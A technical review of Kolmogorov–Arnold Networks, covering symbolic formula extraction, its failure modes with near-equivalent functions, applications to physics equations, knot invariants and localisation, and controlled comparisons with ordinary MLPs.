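If the data contain no noise, an error this small is strong evidence that the names are right. A formula with a wrong name normally differs from the true function by a gap that no choice of constants can close. Splines can shrink such a gap by adding coefficients, but the formula has fewer adjustable numbers than the spline network and fits more than twenty million times better. Seven free combinations of constants are very unlikely to match 1,000 samples to nine decimal places by accident, and even less likely to match new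 samples equally well.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect the formula to hold outside the data. Functions built from sines, exponentials and powers are analytic, meaning that a power series describes them around each point. If two analytic functions agree exactly on an interval, they agree on any larger interval where both are defined. Near-perfect agreement doesn't guarantee this, but it makes it reasonable to trust the formula at x = 3 after seeing only values up to 1. The argument assumes that the true law is also analytic. If the law changes abruptly at x = 2, for instance because a material breaks, data from below 1 won't show it.

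A large error after snapping does not necessarily mean that the chosen functions are wrong. Even with the right functions, training can get stuck at a poor value for one of the constants, especially the frequency of a sine. Restarting with different constants is a quick way to check for this.

The test is much weaker with noisy data. Suppose the true function is sin x on [−1, 1]. The curve 1.28 · tanh(0.79x) stays within 0.0025 of it. Without noise, only the sine reaches an error near zero. If the measurements have random errors of typical size 0.1, the sine leaves an error of about 0.10000 and the tanh about 0.10001. A thousand samples are too few to distinguish these errors, so the user has to choose between the formulas on other grounds.

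### Wrong names with a high R²

The R² of a single curve is much weaker evidence than the final error. The cubic x − x³/6 matches sin x on [−1, 1] with an R² of about 0.99998, higher than the 0.9994 that the correct sine received in pykan's ranking. The tanh above fits even better, with an R² of about 0.99999, and unlike the full cubic, it is in the tutorial's library. Yet at x = 3, outside that interval, the sine is 0.14, the cubic is −1.5 and the tanh is 1.26.

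The cause is the narrow range. Between −1 and 1, sin x only rises, and many functions rise in much the same way. The running example avoids this because it contains sin(πx), which completes a full cycle on that interval, and no tanh can do that. If the formula had contained sin(x) instead, the ranking would have been close to a tie. Users can choose the range of their inputs when they control the experiment, but the range of a hidden node depends on what the earlier layers have learned.

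The shifts and scales add to the problem. Without them a correct function would fail to match, but they also let one function closely approximate another. Near its peak, a cosine looks like a parabola, and a library that contains sin also contains the cosine, through the shift b = π/2. On [−1, 1], a suitably scaled cos(0.2y) matches y² with an R² of 0.9999993, and smaller values of a bring it closer still. At y = 10, the same curve gives about 71 instead of 100. A short enough piece of almost any smooth curve is nearly straight, so a piece of an exponential or a logarithm can fit a straight-line edge.

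*kan package* also shows these substitutions in practice. It runs pykan's automatic mode on exp(sin(πx) + y²) with the full default library, immediately after pruning and without the extra training that the tutorial includes. The software names the three curves sin, cosh and arctan, with R² values of 0.9995, 0.9978 and 0.9997, but only sin is correct. When the user restricts the library to exp, sin and x², the software finds the right names, but x² and exp have lower R² values than the wrong functions they replace: 0.9963 for x² against 0.9978 for cosh, and 0.9980 for exp against 0.9997 for arctan.

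This happens partly because cosh(ay) approaches a parabola as a shrinks, so cosh can always fit a curve about as well as x² can, and partly because the splines were still slightly wrong. R² measures the distance to the learned curve, not to the true function, so it can only distinguish candidates that differ by more than the network's own error. Removing the penalty and training further before choosing any functions is therefore worthwhile. Lower R² values are also weak evidence of a match. In another example on the page, an untrained edge with random coefficients matches a sine with an R² of 0.81.

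*KAN 2.0* describes a case in which choosing the right formula required knowledge of physics. The network had learned the kinetic energy of a relativistic particle, which is proportional to (1 − v²)^(−1/2) − 1 when v is a fraction of the speed of light. Snapping failed at first because this curve combines a square with a power, and the library holds only single functions. The user then fitted the curve with a small [1, 1, 1] KAN, set its first edge to a square, and trained the second. The correct function, x^(−1/2), was among the top five candidates for the second edge, but x^(1/2) had a slightly higher R². With negative values of a and c, a square root also curves upwards as the speed rises, but it stays finite, while the particle's energy grows without limit as its speed approaches that of light. The authors therefore chose x^(−1/2) and concluded that prior knowledge is crucial for such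 judgments.

The user can build knowledge of the function into the fit. *Constitutive Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (CKANs)* (2025), a paper on formulas for how materials respond to stretching, lets the user limit each of the four constants. If a curve must always rise, for instance, the library can contain only rising functions, with a and c at least zero. The paper also calls the range and spacing of the sampled points crucial for identifying the right function. *KAN 2.0* ranks candidates by simplicity as well as fit, which gives x² an advantage over cosh.

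Another safeguard is to try several hypotheses and compare the errors after retraining. *KAN 2.0* saves a copy of the network at each change, so users can go back and try a different one. Its example is the relativistic mass m₀/√(1 − v²/c²). The user had added two inputs, β = v/c and γ = 1/√(1 − β²), and the trained network used both. Removing γ and retraining gave a test error of 6.5 × 10⁻⁴. Removing β instead gave 2.0 × 10⁻⁶, so γ was the better input to keep. The example shows how to test an idea once someone has it, but the comparison was easy because the user had already thought of γ, and the formula is just m₀γ.

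### Why not search for the formula directly?

Liu and colleagues concede that ordinary symbolic regression would be reasonable for their toy example. They argue for KANs on harder problems, where they expect a direct search to fail without giving the user any useful information. A KAN learns its curves through small adjustments by gradient descent, so an imperfect result is usually still close to a good one. The user can see, for example, that two of the curves are parabolas and a third is unclear, fix those two as parabolas, and train again. Liu and colleagues compare this process to surgery on the network.

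They also think KANs let the user choose the library of functions at a better time, after training, when the shapes of the curves are visible. A symbolic regression user has to list the permitted functions before the search begins. According to the *API Reference* for PySR, a symbolic regression program, the search may use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division by default, and the user must add functions such as cos or exp.

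A KAN can still learn a function that is missing from the library. Liu and colleagues trained one on exp(J₀(20x) + y²), where J₀ is a Bessel function, and it learned the rapidly oscillating J₀(20x) as a spline. Since pykan sets each edge separately, a user could assign formulas to the square and the exponential and leave the remaining edge as a numerical curve. This partial formula would isolate the unknown part as a function of x alone, which an expert might recognise.

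I find the argument about missing functions the most convincing and the claim that symbolic regression gives no intermediate results the least convincing. The documentation of SymbolFit, a program that fits data by symbolic regression, shows the output of a run after 1,073 of 3,000 iterations. It includes a "Hall of Fame" of the best formulas so far, with the complexity and error of each, so a user can see which terms keep coming back. The documentation also advises rerunning the search with a different random seed if the candidates are unsatisfactory, which supports the complaint that results depend on luck, but pruned KANs depend on the seed too.

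KANs have no clear advantage on noisy data either. The PySR documentation describes the program as robust to noise because it only minimises an error, and PySR can also smooth the data before the search. Whether a spline or another smoothing method works better will depend on the data.

Symbolic regression tests a whole formula against the data, whereas automatic snapping tests candidate functions for each edge separately against the spline the network learned. The search becomes discrete at this point, because an edge is either a sine or it isn't. Scoring the edges separately greatly reduces the number of fits. With ten functions in the library, three edges have 1,000 possible combinations but need only 30 fits, and 15 edges have 10¹⁵ combinations but need only 150. However, a wrong function on one edge goes unnoticed until the retraining, and the final error does not show which edge is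 wrong. Newer methods, such as the one in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, choose the functions during training and keep splines where no function fits.

For larger networks, naming each curve correctly is not enough to make the model understandable. *KAN 2.0* acknowledges that the combined effect of many curves becomes hard to follow even when each curve is readable, and that a KAN may stay interpretable only while it is fairly small. *KAN 2.0* adds that a formula isn't always the right goal. In chemistry and biology, where systems are often too complicated for a short equation, it may be more useful to learn which inputs matter and which of them act independently. A trained KAN can sometimes show this before the user has named any curves.

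## What the first demonstrations found

Liu and colleagues tried their procedure on physics equations from a textbook, a mathematical dataset about knots, and simulations of electrons. Somebody had already found the answer in each case, which makes the results easy to check. But it also means the experimenters could recognise a formula that a newcomer might have missed, and several of their choices drew on what they already knew.

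### Equations from Feynman's lectures

The first test used 27 equations with two or more variables from the Feynman collection, rewritten without physical units. For one of them, relativistic velocity addition, a program draws random values of u and v between −1 and 1 and computes (u + v)/(1 + uv) for each pair, so the data contain no noise and are known to follow a short formula.

For each equation, Liu and colleagues trained four kinds of network: KANs whose shape they worked out by hand from the formula, KANs with five nodes per layer, the same KANs after pruning, and MLPs with five nodes per layer. All the networks except the hand-built KANs had two to six layers. Liu and colleagues tried three random starting points for each setting and reported the best result.

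KANs and MLPs did about equally well on average. An MLP had the lowest error on 9 of the 27 equations, and pruned KANs beat MLPs on 15. The networks differed in size, because grids of up to 200 intervals could give a KAN far more parameters than an MLP with the same number of nodes.

Liu and colleagues suspect that these equations are too easy to show an advantage for KANs, because their outputs mostly vary smoothly or in one direction. They also tested 15 special functions of two variables, including Bessel functions, many of which oscillate. The best KAN had a lower error than the best MLP on all 15, although some of the MLPs had 100 nodes per layer.

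The pruned KANs were usually smaller than the hand-built ones. For the distance formula √(1 + a² − 2a cos(θ₁ − θ₂)), the hand-built network had six layers, while a pruned network with three layers reached an error below 0.01. Training failed to find the right curves for three of the hand-built networks, including this one, and left them with errors above 0.1, even though their shapes suited the formulas in theory.

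Velocity addition shows the difference in size most clearly. The hand-built network had five layers and the pruned one had two. Liu and colleagues explain this with rapidity, a quantity physicists use in place of velocity because rapidities simply add. The rapidity of u is artanh u, the inverse of tanh, which equals ½ ln((1 + u)/(1 − u)). Since

tanh(a + b) = (tanh a + tanh b)/(1 + tanh a · tanh b),

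setting a = artanh u and b = artanh v gives

(u + v)/(1 + uv) = tanh(artanh u + artanh v).

If u and v are both 0.5, each rapidity is about 0.549 and their sum is 1.099. The tanh of that sum is 0.8, the same value the fraction gives. The 2024 paper prints arctan, the inverse of the ordinary tangent, instead of artanh. Using arctan would give 0.73.

Liu and colleagues suggest that someone who had never heard of rapidity could have discovered it from the KAN. Their results only partly support this. The identity needs a single middle node, as in a [2, 1, 1] KAN, but their smallest adequate network was [2, 2, 1]. It had the right depth, but with a second middle node, its curves may not have been rapidities. The extra node may have been needed because artanh u grows without limit as u approaches 1, and a spline cannot fit it there.

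### The signature of a knot

In mathematics a knot is a closed loop in space, and two knots count as the same if one can be deformed into the other without cutting it. Mathematicians tell knots apart by their invariants, quantities that such deformations leave unchanged. Some invariants come from geometry and others from algebra.

In 2021 a team at Google DeepMind trained an MLP to predict one algebraic invariant, the signature, from 17 other invariants. By measuring how strongly each input affected the prediction, they found three that mattered most. These were the longitudinal translation λ (not the penalty strength of the previous section) and the real and imaginary parts, μ_r and μ_i, of the meridional translation. Mathematicians then noticed that the signature closely follows a quantity they called the slope,

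λμ_r/(μ_r² + μ_i²),

and proved a bound on the gap between the slope and twice the signature.

Liu and colleagues gave the same 17 inputs to a [17, 1, 14] KAN, which has one output for each of 14 possible values of the signature. With G = 3 and cubic splines, its 31 curves have 186 spline coefficients. It predicted the signature correctly for 81.6% of the test knots. They compared this with DeepMind's MLP, for which they reported 78.0% accuracy and about 300,000 parameters.

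Later experiments soon undermined the comparison. In SHI-Labs' *CompactNet* (2024), a public code repository, a group at Georgia Tech reran DeepMind's network with few changes to the code and got 81.4% accuracy with what they counted as 190,214 parameters. They also trained much smaller MLPs. One with two hidden nodes and 78 parameters reached 80.9%, and another with two layers of 50 nodes reached 87.2%. A 122-parameter MLP matched the KAN's 81.6% when they picked a favourable random seed and trained it for longer, but scored 77.7% without those changes. Seed and training time thus made about as much difference as Liu and colleagues had found between the KAN and DeepMind's network.

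Liu and colleagues added a note to their paper saying that an MLP with 60 parameters reaches 80% accuracy, and welcomed this as a sign that such problems need little computing power. But they kept the original comparison in the main text of the 2025 published version. SHI-Labs' results show that the problem is easy for small networks in general, so a small KAN's accuracy is not evidence for its design.

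The KAN did make it easier to see which inputs mattered. In the drawing of the trained network, the curve for μ_r was by far the most solid, those for μ_i and λ were faint, and the rest almost vanished. DeepMind's team needed a separate calculation to find the same three variables. A [3, 1, 14] KAN trained on only these three reached 78.2% accuracy. The two teams disagreed about which part of the meridional translation mattered more. DeepMind's method ranked μ_i higher, but a KAN with only μ_r as input reached 65.0%, against 43.8% with only μ_i.

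To get a formula, Liu and colleagues then trained KANs of three shapes on the three variables and used the software to assign a symbolic function to every learned curve. They made two more attempts by hand.

| Formula | How they obtained it | Test accuracy | R² with the signature | R² with formula A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mathematicians working with DeepMind (the slope) | 83.1% | 0.946 | 1 |
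| B | [3, 1] KAN, automatic | 62.6% | 0.837 | 0.897 |
| C | [3, 1, 1] KAN, automatic | 71.9% | 0.871 | 0.934 |
| D | [3, 2, 1] KAN, automatic | 84.0% | 0.947 | 0.997 |
| E | [3, 2, 1] KAN, refitted as a ratio of polynomials | 82.8% | 0.946 | 0.997 |
| F | One [3, 1] KAN divided by another | 77.8% | 0.925 | 0.977 |

Formula D is the most accurate, slightly ahead of the human formula. It nests sines, tangents, arctangents and exponentials and contains about twenty fitted constants. Its values nearly match those of formula A on these knots (R² = 0.997), yet the slope is unrecognisable in it. The KAN had learned almost the right function, but matching its curves one by one to named functions did not produce a readable formula.

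Formula E comes much closer:

4.76λμ_r/(3.09μ_i + 6.05μ_r² + 3.54μ_i²).

Dividing the top and bottom by 6.05 gives 0.79λμ_r/(μ_r² + 0.59μ_i² + 0.51μ_i). The numerator has the right form. The denominator has an extra term in μ_i, and its two squares have different coefficients, whereas in the slope the coefficients are equal because the squares together form the squared length of a complex number. Liu and colleagues obtained this formula only by assuming that the answer was a ratio of two polynomials, as the slope is. They present it as a case where KANs need extra assumptions from the user.

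Formula F leaves out μ_i, although the networks received it as an input. It is about five percentage points less accurate than formula A, so a formula with fewer variables can still predict fairly well.

The previous section's test, whether the error drops almost to zero once all the names are right, does not work here because the slope predicts the signature only approximately. Even the formula that led to a theorem is wrong for about one knot in six. D and A differ in accuracy by less than one percentage point, which is too little to choose between them. A is better because it is short and mathematicians could prove something about it.

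### Looking for relations without a target

DeepMind's team had to decide in advance to predict the signature. The 18 invariants can be divided into inputs and outputs in 262,142 ways, so Liu and colleagues tried to avoid the choice by looking for invariants that are related to one another.

They treated the real knots as positive examples. To make negative ones, they shuffled each column of the table separately, which keeps the values of every invariant but destroys the relations between them. Then they trained an [18, 1, 1] KAN to output 1 for real knots and 0 for shuffled ones. They fixed the last edge as a narrow bell curve centred at zero, which outputs 1 only when its input is close to zero. To succeed, the network has to find curves g₁ to g₁₈ for which

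g₁(x₁) + … + g₁₈(x₁₈) ≈ 0

holds for real knots and usually fails for shuffled ones.

"KAN: Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks" first tested its method for finding relations among variables on six synthetic variables. The third was exp(sin(x₁) + x₂²), the fifth was the cube of the fourth, and the sixth was unrelated to the others. Training with one random seed revealed the first relation, and training with another revealed the second. For the knot data, 200 networks were trained, using 100 seeds with each of two penalty strengths, and the results fell into three groups.

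One group linked the signature to μ_r and λ, the relation DeepMind had studied. In another, the curves looked like logarithms and gave log V = log μ_r + log λ, or V = μ_rλ, which is true by the definition of the cusp volume V. The last group linked the length of a short geodesic (a shortest closed path in the space around the knot) to the injectivity radius. A scatter plot showed that the length is at most twice the radius, which geometers already knew.

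Liu and colleagues write that they have found nothing new this way, but the relations seem to be real, and the method found them without guidance on where to look. However, a network with one hidden node can express only relations that become sums after a separate function is applied to each variable. Liu and colleagues hope that deeper KANs will find more.

### Where electrons get stuck

In a perfectly regular crystal, an electron's wave can spread through the whole material. Disorder can confine the wave to a small region, which stops the electron from carrying current. This is called Anderson localisation. Some materials have both spread-out and confined states, separated by a critical energy called the mobility edge. Finding a formula for the mobility edge means finding a function g that is positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other.

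Liu and colleagues generated data from three one-dimensional models whose exact mobility edges physicists had already derived. For each simulated state, they computed a measure of how far it spreads, which is 0 for confined states and 1 for fully spread ones. They trained KANs to classify the states and fixed the function on the network's last edge as an S-shaped curve, so that everything before it forms g.

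In the simplest model, Alice assumes that the boundary has the form λ = h(E), where λ is now the strength of the potential and E is the energy. She fixes the network's edge for λ as a straight line and lets the network learn h as a spline. The learned curve matches the exact result well, but she supplied most of the structure, and the result is a plot rather than a formula.

The next model, the generalised Aubry–André model (GAAM), has another parameter, α, and a phase φ. Alice trains a [4, 2, 1, 1] KAN to 98.7% accuracy. Its drawing shows that φ has no influence and that nearly all the curves look straight or quadratic. She therefore restricts the function library to those two kinds and runs the automatic mode, which gives a formula with about 99% accuracy:

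1.52E² + 21.06αE + 0.66E + 3.55α² + 0.91α + 45.13λ − 54.45 = 0.

Multiplying g by a constant does not move the boundary, so one can divide by 21.06 to compare the result with theory:

- KAN: αE + 2.14λ − 2.59 + (0.07E² + 0.03E + 0.17α² + 0.04α) = 0
- Theory: αE + 2λ − 2 = 0

The KAN's formula contains both the product αE and the linear term in λ, and the terms in brackets are small. This is the best of the localisation results. But the constant is off by almost 30%, which moves the boundary. When α and E are both zero, the boundary is at λ = 1 in theory but at about 1.21 in the KAN's formula. Accuracy counts every state in the sample, including the many far from the boundary, so 99% does not mean that the boundary is right to within 1%.

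Liu and colleagues suggest that Alice could get close to the true answer by deleting the small terms and rounding the remaining constants to whole numbers. But 2.59 rounds to 3, and the correct value is 2. Unless she already knew the answer, she would need to delete the small terms, retrain the remaining constants and see what values they settle on.

The modified Aubry–André model (MAAM) was harder. Electrons can hop between distant sites in this model, and the rate falls off exponentially with distance at a speed set by a parameter p. The exact boundary is

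E + e^p − λ cosh p = 0,

which classifies 98.6% of the states correctly. Alice's first network, again [4, 2, 1, 1], reaches only about 75%. A [4, 3, 1, 1] KAN reaches 98.4%, almost as good as the exact formula, and again it ignores φ. With a large function library, the automatic mode turns it into a formula that scores 97.1% but contains a sine of a sum of a sine and two arctangents, as well as an exponential of a squared sum. It has no visible connection to the true one.

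Alice then works by hand. She prunes the larger network to [4, 2, 1, 1], which keeps 97.7% accuracy. A network of this shape had failed when she trained it from the start, so pruning a larger one helped here. Next she sets all the curves except those that depend on p to straight lines or parabolas, and the accuracy stays at 97.7%. Liu and colleagues describe two ways to handle the remaining curves. If Alice guesses that they are cosh functions, retraining gives 96.9%. If she has no such guess and uses parabolas again, she gets a simpler formula with 95.4% accuracy.

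Each choice made the formula shorter, and the last one also made it less accurate. Liu and colleagues describe this as a knob that the user can turn between simplicity and accuracy. Neither final formula is the true one. Even after the correct guess, the function appears as cosh(0.11p + 0.4) and as the square of cosh(0.53p + 0.16), where theory has cosh p and e^p. With such small factors in front of p, cosh is close to a parabola, and this resemblance also led to the wrong choice in pykan's automatic mode on the running example.

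The guess of cosh also came from people who already had the exact formula. A student without it would have seen that cosh fits 1.5 points better than a parabola, but would have had no particular reason to try cosh rather than an exponential or a fourth power. Still, the example shows that someone with a good idea can test it quickly.

### Starting from what scientists know

The follow-up paper *KAN 2.0*, published in *Physical Review X* in 2025, begins by calling the earlier definition of interpretability "somewhat narrow" because it meant almost nothing except extracting formulas. It adds a middle level between knowing which variables matter and having a full formula. This level is the structure of the relationship, for example that two variables contribute separately and their effects add.

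For the middle level, *KAN 2.0* offers tests based on derivatives. If f(x, y) is a sum g(x) + h(y), then changing y does not affect the slope in x, so the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂x∂y is zero everywhere. The same test detects products when applied to the logarithm of f. A KAN trained on qvB/m, the acceleration of a particle with charge q and mass m moving at speed v at right angles to a magnetic field B, passes the test for products. The user can then train a second network with that structure built in and identify the function each of its curves represents, one at a time.

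The tests need only a differentiable function, so they also work on MLPs. In the simple examples in *KAN 2.0*, both KANs and MLPs led to the correct structure after enough training. The method can mislead, however, because a network can match a function closely while its second derivatives are badly wrong. A tiny, rapid ripple barely changes the output but greatly changes the second derivative.

*KAN 2.0* also introduces a compiler, which reverses formula extraction by converting a written formula into a network. It is meant to let scientists start from what they already believe and correct it with data. A compiled network has no spare edges, so it has little room to learn anything new. The user therefore adds nodes or layers whose curves start at zero, and disturbs them slightly because training cannot adjust them otherwise.

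The main test of this approach concerns how a material responds to stretching. The inputs are the nine numbers F₁₁ to F₃₃ that describe a deformation, and the output is one component of the stress. The data came from a standard model of rubber-like materials, with deformations small enough that a simpler linear law is roughly right. For the component P₁₁, the user compiled the linear law (loss 10⁻²), trained it (6 × 10⁻³), and then added the determinant of F, which measures the change in volume, as an extra input (2 × 10⁻⁴). Naming the curves then gave

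P₁₁ = 0.42(F₁₁² + F₁₂² + F₁₃² − 1) + 0.28 log(det F),

with a loss of 3 × 10⁻¹¹. This is the law that generated the data, whose constants are 5/12 and 5/18. The decisive step was to add the determinant, and the user had to assume that it mattered.

For the component P₁₂, the same approach failed. Starting from the linear law, 0.42(F₁₂ + F₂₁), the user ended with that law plus minor corrections and a loss of 7 × 10⁻³. Starting from a random network instead led to the correct formula,

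P₁₂ = 0.42(F₁₁F₂₁ + F₁₂F₂₂ + F₁₃F₂₃),

with a loss of 6 × 10⁻⁹. For small deformations F₁₁ and F₂₂ are close to 1, so the first two products are close to F₂₁ and F₁₂. The linear law was therefore a good approximation, and training stayed near it. The *KAN 2.0* team warn against generalising from this, and expect that a rough starting point may help on larger problems. They also say that rediscovering the exact formulas is not the main result, since prior knowledge influenced the process. In their view, the benefit is that users can test their guesses easily.

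### Conserved quantities, Lagrangians and a black hole

The other physics examples in *KAN 2.0* also use a network in place of an unknown function in an established equation. A conserved quantity, such as energy, is a function H of a system's state whose value stays constant as the system moves. If the state z changes at the rate f(z), then H is conserved exactly when f(z) · ∇H(z) = 0. For a mass on a spring, in suitable units, the position x changes at a rate equal to the momentum p, and p changes at the rate −x. The energy ½(x² + p²) has the gradient (x, p), so f(z) · ∇H(z) = (p, −x) · (x, p) = 0.

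The team trained a KAN to satisfy this condition for a mass that oscillates in two directions. Three random seeds produced three different textbook conserved quantities, the energy in each direction and the angular momentum. The method needs the equations of motion as input, so it finds consequences of known laws. Any function of a conserved quantity is also conserved, so the condition alone does not ensure that a network learns the familiar form.

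A Lagrangian is a single function, usually kinetic minus potential energy, from which a system's equations of motion can be derived. Earlier researchers had trained MLPs to learn Lagrangians from accelerations, but training was often unstable because it divides by a mass-like quantity that can come close to zero. Compiling the ordinary kinetic energy, half the squared velocity, into the KAN at the start avoids this. For a pendulum, the kinetic part then stayed unchanged and the other part correctly became 1 − cos q, where q is the angle. In the second case, the relativistic particle from the previous section, the user had to choose between two functions using their knowledge of physics.

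KANs did worse on the black-hole example. Karl Schwarzschild's description of a black hole has a hidden symmetry that becomes visible after a change of the time coordinate, which took physicists 17 years to find. Liu and the physicist Max Tegmark had already shown that an MLP can find this change in minutes. The team tried a KAN on the same task, assuming that only time changes and that the change depends only on the distance r from the centre. With one input and one output, the KAN was a single spline.

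The MLP reached a loss of 10⁻⁸, while the KAN got stuck at 10⁻³. The time shift and its negative are both valid solutions, and the KAN had learned one on the left of a point and the other on the right, with a large error where they met. About one seed in three gave a smooth curve. The team then trained the KAN to copy the MLP's smooth solution and refined its grid to 1,000 intervals, which brought the loss down to 10⁻¹⁵. The KAN ended up far more precise than the MLP, but it needed the MLP's solution to get there. This example did not involve extracting a formula.

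### Structure instead of symbols

Ziming Liu, the first author of both papers, has since moved further away from treating formulas as the goal. In the essay *Achieving AGI Intelligently*, he argues that AI should rely less on scale and more on structure, and stresses that structure does not mean symbols. He sorts problems by how far they can be compressed. Physics-like problems reduce to short formulas. Chemistry-like problems have a clear structure, but formulas describe them only approximately. Biology-like problems allow little compression and mostly yield statistical regularities.

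Liu rates symbolic methods as excellent on the first kind and poor on the others. Standard neural networks can in principle handle all three, but he considers them wasteful on the first two. He places KANs between these approaches because they assume that functions are built from simpler functions without prescribing which ones. KANs should then produce formulas where the problem allows them and looser patterns elsewhere.

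Liu's essay reports no experiments, so its rating of structure-based methods as good on all three kinds of problem is a prediction. The demonstrations so far cover only part of that range. The Feynman equations, the electron models and the rubber law are all physics-like, since a short formula generated the data or describes the boundary exactly. The knot data come closest to the middle category, because the best short formula is only approximate. On those data, the KAN's drawing showed which three variables mattered, but the automatic formulas were either inaccurate or unreadable.

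## Comparisons with ordinary networks

On the knot data, MLPs with fewer than a hundred parameters did about as well as the KAN. The other accuracy results need the same check. A KAN might beat an MLP because it has a curve on every connection, because splines suit smooth formulas wherever they appear in a network, or because the MLP had poor settings. Some algebra and a series of controlled tests help separate these explanations.

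### A KAN layer as a weight matrix

Output j of a KAN layer with n inputs is

y_j = Σ_i [ w_{ji} · silu(x_i) + Σ_m c_{jim} B_m(x_i) ],

with the scale factor w_s multiplied into the coefficients c. Training adjusts w and c, but the bumps B_m are fixed functions. If all the edges leaving an input share one grid, the bumps don't depend on j either, so a program can compute them once for each input and collect the results in a list:

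z = (silu(x₁), B₁(x₁), …, B_{G+k}(x₁), silu(x₂), B₁(x₂), …).

The list z has n(G + k + 1) entries, and the layer computes y = Cz, where the matrix C contains all the trainable parameters. A KAN layer is therefore a fixed expansion of each input followed by an ordinary weight matrix.

For example, take a single input x, leave out the silu term, and use three tent-shaped bumps centred at −1, 0 and 1. At x = −0.5 the tents have the values 0.5, 0.5 and 0. An edge with coefficients (1, 0, 1) computes |x|, and an edge with coefficients (−1, 0, 1) computes x. Stacking the two rows of coefficients gives a matrix that turns (0.5, 0.5, 0) into (0.5, −0.5), the correct values of |x| and x.

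Deep KANs and MLPs both alternate weight matrices with a nonlinear step. In an MLP, this step is a fixed function that turns each node's value into one number, while in a KAN it is an expansion that turns the value into nine numbers (with G = 5 and k = 3).

The expansion is fixed only between grid updates, because each update moves the bumps. If every edge has its own grid, each edge also needs its own expansion, which makes z much longer and most entries of C zero.

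### Are the two kinds of network the same?

Vikas Dhiman, who had written a review of the KAN paper, summarised it on the forum LessWrong under the name wecacuee. He thought it a good paper but "more hype than substance", and made four criticisms:

- KANs are MLPs with a spline basis as the activation function (the nonlinear function an MLP applies at its nodes). The algebra above bears him out.
- MLPs have learnable activation functions too, depending on what one calls an activation function. A weight times a fixed function, w·σ(x), is already an adjustable curve, although training can only change its height.
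- The paper hardly uses the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, so the name is unjustified. He would have called the design "spline activation function deep neural networks". Liu and colleagues did indeed drop both the theorem's fixed shape and its guarantee.
- KANs do not beat the curse of dimensionality, or if they do, MLPs will too. The later work by Ni and colleagues supports both halves of this.

In a blog post, *Philosophical thoughts on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Ziming Liu responds to the claim that KANs and ordinary networks are the same because they can express the same functions. He compares this to calling a human being and a cup the same because both consist of atoms. Networks with equal expressive power can still differ in how well they train and generalise, and in how easily people can interpret them. He adds that, since KANs are good at science, there must be something they are not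 good at.

The analogy shows that the two kinds of network could differ, but we need evidence to show that they do. Some of it comes from work on converting each kind into the other. Schoots, Villani and uit de Bos (2025), in *Relating Piecewise Linear Kolmogorov Arnold Networks to ReLU Networks*, give explicit conversions in both directions for curves made of straight pieces. ReLU, a common activation function, returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. A tent centred at 0 equals ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), so three ReLU nodes can replace it exactly.

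*On the expressiveness and spectral bias of KANs* (Wang, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares MLPs with KANs whose splines can have any degree k. It proves that a KAN with W nodes per layer, at most 2L layers and a grid of two intervals can reproduce any MLP with L layers, W nodes per layer and ReLU activations. Conversely, a KAN without silu terms can be rewritten as an MLP with (G + 2k + 1)W² nodes per layer, where G is the number of grid intervals. If W = 5, G = 5 and k = 3, that is 300 nodes. A weight matrix between two such layers has 90,000 entries, whereas a KAN layer with five inputs and five outputs has 200 spline coefficients.

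The gap arises partly because every edge has its own grid. If the edges leaving a node share a grid, the same construction needs only 60 nodes per layer, or 3,600 weights. Wang and colleagues do not know whether deeper MLPs could use fewer weights. Still, KANs with fine grids may express some functions more compactly than ReLU networks. They do not have this advantage over an MLP with spline activations, which can use the same bumps.

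MLPs usually learn the slowly varying part of a function before its rapid oscillations, a tendency known as spectral bias. Wang and colleagues analysed a single-layer KAN, whose output depends linearly on its coefficients, and concluded that it should have much less of this bias. Their experiments with deeper KANs were consistent with this. Less spectral bias helps when the target oscillates, as a Bessel function does, but they think it also explains why KANs fit noise more readily than MLPs. Noise adds wiggles to the learned curves that a user later has to match to formulas.

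### The first controlled test

In *KAN or MLP*, Yu, Yu and Wang (2024) objected that earlier comparisons had used networks that differed in size or amount of computation. They trained many KANs and MLPs and compared the best of each at the same number of parameters, and again at the same number of arithmetic operations.

A KAN with cubic splines and G = 5 has 11 parameters per connection, while an MLP has one. Computing the spline basis functions by the usual recursion takes about 262 operations per connection, compared with two in an MLP. A KAN must therefore be much smaller than an MLP to have the same number of parameters, and smaller still to use the same number of operations.

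| Task | Datasets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General machine learning | 8 | MLP ahead on 6, KAN on 1, about equal on 1 |
| Images | 8 | MLP ahead on all |
| Audio | 2 | MLP ahead on both |
| Text | 2 | MLP ahead on 1; on the other, the winner depends on the measure |
| Data generated by formulas | 8 | KAN ahead on 7 at equal parameters; roughly level at equal operations |

KANs generally outperformed ordinary networks only on the formula data, which consisted of eight functions that Yu and colleagues took from the original KAN paper. When both networks used the same number of operations, that lead mostly disappeared, with the KAN ahead on two functions and behind on one.

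MLPs with learnable B-spline activations matched or beat the KANs on all eight functions in the formula data. Splines also brought MLPs level with KANs on two general datasets where plain MLPs had trailed, but they made little difference on images. Whether the spline came before or after the weights hardly mattered, nor did whether each connection or each node had its own spline. The accuracy benefit therefore came from the splines rather than from putting a separate one on every connection.

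Yu and colleagues also found the opposite of an earlier result about forgetting. A network trained on one task and then another usually gets worse at the first. The KAN paper had reported that KANs avoid this on a series of one-dimensional functions, because each example changes a spline only near its own input value. Yu and colleagues trained networks on images of the digits 0 to 2, then 3 to 5, then 6 to 9. With 0.4 million parameters, the KAN ended with 95.1% accuracy on the last group and 0% on the first two. The MLP ended with 87.7% on the last group and 74.5% and 64.6% on the first two.

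The likely reason is that each task in the one-dimensional test had its own stretch of the input axis, whereas images of different digits contain much the same range of pixel values. Training on a 7 therefore alters the parts of the splines that the network had used for a 1.

### Later tests

The April 2024 abstract of "KAN: Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks" stated that KANs outperform MLPs in accuracy and interpretability. The published version limits the same sentence to "small-scale AI + Science tasks".

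Hou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Assessment of Claims, Performance, and Practical Viability*, reviewed earlier comparisons and went further, concluding that KANs outperform MLPs only in symbolic regression. They rely heavily on earlier tests, including the one by Yu and colleagues, so their conclusion does not independently confirm that test's results. They mainly add the explanation that splines assume a function is smooth. Most scientific formulas are smooth, whereas images have sharp edges and text consists of discrete symbols. They suggest treating a KAN's failure as a sign that the data are not smooth.

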